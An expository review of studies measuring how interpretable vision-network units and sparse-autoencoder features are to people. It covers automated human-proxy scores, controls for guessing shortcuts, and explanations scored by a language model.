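The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 for zero. The constant α controls how quickly a difference in similarity raises the probability. It is the only number the researchers fitted to human data, using 5% of the units in the dataset. For example, if the correct query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.4 to the others, while the wrong query has 0.4 and 0.5, the differences are 0.2 and −0.1. The bracket is then 0.3, so p is above 0.5. If the two differences are equal, p is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

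The scores agree closely with the human scores. Averaged over each network and experimental condition in the dataset, the two have a correlation of 0.98. For individual units the correlation is 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the researchers estimated a perfect predictor would reach. Even a perfect predictor would be limited because each human score is based on only about 30 answers and is therefore noisy.

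They also made predictions in advance. In both Inception V1 and ResNet-50, they computed the score for units that nobody had tested and selected the 42 highest and the 42 lowest. The highest group averaged 0.99 and the lowest about 0.6. When 236 people then did the task, they did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring units, and in between on randomly chosen ones. The correlation between the machine and human scores was 0.85.

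This is strong evidence that the score can stand in for people on this task. However, DreamSim's only information about the network under study is the images it is given, and comparing them reproduces the human results almost as well as the noise allows. This strengthens the objection that participants can succeed by matching images that look alike, which applies equally to a high machine score.

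### Differences between 835 networks

Using the new automated score, the researchers repeated the 2023 comparison with 835 networks and more than 70 million units. According to the score's project page, the same work with human participants would have cost around a billion dollars. All the networks had at least some training on ImageNet, and the researchers used natural exemplars as references.

Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with Inception V1 highest. This time the analysis covered every layer except the first and last, though only certain layers in transformers, so the choice of layers in 2023 is unlikely to explain why Inception V1 did so well. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 human scores with photographs had shown no such relation, but a moderate one would be hard to detect with only nine networks.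 Accuracy itself may not be the cause, since more accurate networks also tend to be newer and to differ in design.

The best units were about equally clear in every network. Networks differed mainly in their least clear units, and those with the widest spread had a distinct group of units with scores only slightly above 0.5. A network can therefore have a low average because it contains many units that people could not interpret from such images, even if its other units are as clear as those of Inception V1.

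Zimmermann and colleagues also found that wider layers, which have more units, tended to score higher, as they had expected from the superposition hypothesis. But deeper layers also scored higher for most layer types, and wide layers are often deep, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. If width does help, widening a network's layers would raise scores, but adding more layers would not have the same benefit.

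The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and measured its score after each of 100 passes through the data. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that a network first learns simple features such as colours and basic shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. This is the reverse of Olah's valley, although a large network early in training is not the same as a small network that has finished training.

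The ResNet-50 scored best very early in training, which complicates the plan to train networks for a high interpretability score. A developer who optimised for the score alone might get units that respond to simple things and are of little use.

In a first exploratory test, the group applied the score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder, whose features are supposed to be clearer than a network's own units. They found no systematic difference.

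## Sparse autoencoders and a challenge to the task itself, 2024 to 2026

The human studies and the automated score that followed them mostly measured single units. If networks store features in superposition, these scores may be a poor guide to how understandable a network is. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become the most popular way to look for those features.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

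An SAE takes a layer's activations for an image, or for one patch of it, as a list of numbers e. It converts them into a much longer list z, in which most entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild e from z:

z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c)

ê = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b and c are offsets, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is one entry in the dictionary, the pattern of unit activations that belongs to one feature. The matching number in z is the strength of that feature. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this quantity small:

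‖e − ê‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant drops the second part and keeps only the few largest entries of z.

Suppose a layer has only two units. Cats activate the first, trees the second, and cars both. The first unit is polysemantic, but an SAE with the dictionary entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can still separate cats, trees and cars. It will represent the activations (1, 1) as one car, not as a cat and a tree, because its training favors one active feature over two. This would be a mistake for a photograph of a cat in a tree. Such mistakes should be rarer in a layer with hundreds of units, where the patterns overlap less.

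An SAE does well if it reconstructs the activations from few features, whether or not people recognise those features. Researchers therefore still have to test whether the features are easier to understand than units.

### Units compared with dictionary features

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues made this comparison using the Tübingen group's task in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026). An earlier version appeared as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). Julien Colin had also worked on MACO, the improved feature visualization method.

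The researchers started with 80 ResNet-50 units from the 2023 study of scale. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler relative of the SAE, to break down the layer's activations for those photographs into ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. This paired each unit with a dictionary feature from the same photographs.

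Participants saw reference photographs for either units or dictionary features and chose between two query images as before. The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392.

| Experiment | Units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers matched the categories to fix a flaw in the task. In one trial, the weakly activating references made it obvious that the unit did not respond to monkeys, so a participant could reject the query image with a monkey without knowing what the unit did respond to. In the later experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. This widened the gap between units and dictionary features from about five points to nine, but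 when the researchers looked through the trials, they found that the fix had only partly worked.

The design may favour dictionary features somewhat. A pattern common among 300 photographs will tend to have top images that look alike, whether or not the network treats it as a feature. To check that the features mattered to the network, the researchers switched off each unit or feature and measured how much the network's output changed. Units and dictionary features mattered about equally in ResNet-50, and dictionary features mattered slightly more in VGG16. The researchers had claimed in the 2024 version that networks rely significantly more on dictionary features, but the revised results for ResNet-50 do not support this.

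Other evidence suggests that units are the wrong thing to explain. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and finds the components more complete and more interpretable. However, two kinds of SAE had shown no systematic advantage on the Tübingen group's automated score.

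The choice between units and features can also change which network looks clearer. People did about equally well on the units of ResNet-50 and VGG16, but with dictionary features ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead. Colin and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons based on units, including those by Zimmermann's group, may need reinterpretation. The warning is reasonable, but it comes from two networks and a difference well below the ten points that the Tübingen group considered important in practice. (The 2024 version also reports the Tübingen conclusion the wrong way round, as if scale did improve interpretability, probably because a "not" went missing.)

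### Right answers without informative references

The trial with the monkeys raised the more general question of how often people can find the right answer without knowing what a unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, two networks from the 2023 study. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. The display now contained almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%.

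They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants), both significantly above chance. The researchers attribute this to elimination, as in the trial with the monkeys. In the 2020 laboratory study, people who saw no references had scored close to chance, but that check could not reveal the shortcut because it also removed the weakly activating images.

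The Tübingen group's automated score may benefit from the same shortcut, because it also compares the query images with the weakly activating references.

Because the two networks have different baselines, their 2023 scores are not directly comparable. Colin and colleagues subtract each baseline from the score, which reverses the ranking:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
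| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Score corrected for guessing | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The last row is not in their paper. It applies the usual correction for guessing, which takes into account that a network with a higher baseline has less room for improvement. Suppose that people understand a share k of the trials and always get those right, and that in the rest they do as well as the baseline b. Their score is then k + (1 − k)b, which gives:

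k = (score − b) / (1 − b)

This is 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32, or about 57% for both. The two networks therefore tie under the standard correction, and the reversal depends on the choice of subtraction.

Neither calculation is precise. Each of the four percentages has a margin of error of roughly two points, so the 3.4-point difference between the two gains has a margin of about four. The scores and baselines also come from different participants. Colin and colleagues had measured 78.8% for ResNet-50 on nearly the same units in their earlier study, and using that figure would lower its corrected score to 47%. They did not repeat the original task for ViT-B/32, so it is unclear whether its score would have fallen too.

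The control experiment undermines the exact ranking of the nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, because seven of them have no measured baseline. It is much weaker evidence against the paper's main conclusion. If the other two networks tie, the transformer is no clearer than the older ResNet-50, and even subtracting their baselines puts the transformer only about three points ahead. The conclusion would be in doubt if Inception V1, which no network had beaten, had a much higher baseline than the newer networks. Colin and colleagues themselves cite the 2023 study as evidence that scale alone does not guarantee interpretability.

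### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The group then designed two tasks that had no wrong answer to eliminate. They trained SAEs on the last layer of six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled photographs (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B), two from images without labels (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two from images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP). For each of 559 photographs, the group selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification, giving about 500 to 1,300 different features per network.

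Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each one, and a synthetic image made with MACO. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

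The researchers scored each click using the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap with lower values than the clicked spot, and m the share with values below the average. The score is 0.5 × p/m for a click below the average and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) for a click above it. If 80% of the heatmap is below average, a click on a spot with a higher value than 90% of the heatmap scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75.

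The descriptions received two scores. *Plausibility*, which has a chance level of 0.19, is how well a description matches the image patches where the feature is most active, as judged by a model that compares images with text. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives each network's median, with click scores out of 100.

| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
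|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-B scored higher on all three measures than the four similarly sized networks trained without labels. People felt most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement.

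The click results depend partly on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with another heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over the best of the four shrank from about six points to one, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The scoring also only partly corrects for unequal baselines. Someone who clicks at random will average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of the heatmap that is below average, so they will score 0.5 if that fraction is half but only 0.35 if it is 80%. A group of participants who clicked without seeing any explanation would provide a proper baseline.

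Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these measures and the networks' performance on three vision benchmarks, and they describe interpretability and performance as largely independent. Six networks are too few to support this, because a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations with image classification and segmentation ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which is compatible with no relation but also with a fairly strong tendency for more capable networks to be harder to interpret. The clearest positive result is that networks scored higher if their features were active in small, confined regions, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99.

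The study also provides little evidence about scale, since five of the six networks are about the same size. In the only clean comparison, between ViT-S and ViT-B, the larger network had a higher click score, higher agreement and almost the same plausibility. One pair cannot overturn the 2023 result, especially since the new study covered only each network's last layer, while the 2023 study sampled units from many layers.

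### Explanations scored by a language model

Both new tasks still need human participants. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score explanations of a language model's neurons without human participants. One model, the explainer, takes passages of text along with a neuron's activation for each word or part of a word, and generates an explanation. Another model, the simulator, takes the explanation and further passages, and predicts the neuron's activations on those passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

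Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method to images by turning them into text:

1. They trained an SAE on a vision network's activations for small patches of images.
2. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model described each square.
3. For a given feature, a language model read the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and wrote down what seemed to activate the feature.
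4. The language model then used this explanation to predict the activation of every square in five other strongly activating images and five random ones, again from captions.
5. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

The model described one feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions reached a correlation of 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one test, the average score dropped from 0.35 to about zero.

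Volunteers did the explaining and predicting themselves, to test whether people would give scores similar to the machine's. Across 14 images, the human and machine scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.87. The comparison used 16 people and only two features, tree branches and water, both of which most participants recognised. It gives little reason to trust the machine score on obscure features, where a substitute for human judgment would be most useful.

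Chiaburu and colleagues then compared their score with six common SAE metrics across 27 combinations of SAE type, network and image collection. The metrics included how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how few features it uses at a time and how similar the images that activate a feature are. None was strongly correlated with the language-model score. Only three pairs of metrics were strongly correlated with each other, and two of those correlations were contrary to expectation. For example, SAEs that used fewer features at a time tended to have more near-duplicates in their dictionaries.

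The metrics disagreed on whether SAE features are clearer than a network's own units. For the last layer of one network, the language-model score favoured the SAE (0.35 against 0.28), while the image-similarity measure favoured the units. Since the captions lose visual detail, a low language-model score may reflect poor captions rather than an obscure feature.

Language-model scoring also allows shortcuts that ignore the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a variant in which a model reads an explanation and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. In one public collection, most of the passages that activate a feature are cut so that the strongest activation falls on the middle word. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked was right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the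 language models. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software because the collection does not store them. On OpenAI's original data, which lists each neuron's most strongly activating passages first, a rule that predicts activity in the first five passages beat GPT-4's published predictions, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.16.

This is the same weakness as in the forced-choice task, where people could do better than chance without informative references. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score possible without the explanation. A sound test is achievable, because on passages cut at random positions, one model reached a correlation of 0.33 when given the real explanations and almost zero when given shuffled ones. Shuffled explanations would be a useful control for the image version too, because shuffling the captions shows only that the predictions depend on the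 captions.

### Tests with known concepts

The two studies by Colin's group build directly on the Tübingen experiments. Chiaburu and colleagues do not cite those experiments, and the other recent evaluations start from the literature on SAEs and language models, though some address the same problems.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs that people had already labelled, for instance with the colours and patterns of birds, instead of recruiting participants. They matched SAE features to these labels, then used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Like the Tübingen occlusion experiment, this tests causes by intervening on the image. An edit can isolate an attribute much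 more precisely than a grey or coloured square, but the method does not test whether a person could predict how the features would change.

Klotz and colleagues also applied several metrics to untrained SAEs, which should score badly. The measure based on image similarity barely distinguished them from trained ones, and the untrained SAE scored higher on another metric. The matching and editing tests did separate the two. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, so adding features does not necessarily make an SAE easier to interpret.

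Averaging over all features equally can also make an SAE seem easier to interpret than its most important features are. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that in SAEs for language models, the features with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret than the rest, and more often redundant. The Tübingen scores are also unweighted averages over units, so they could hide a similar imbalance in vision networks. Colin and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2026 by selecting the features that contributed most to each classification.
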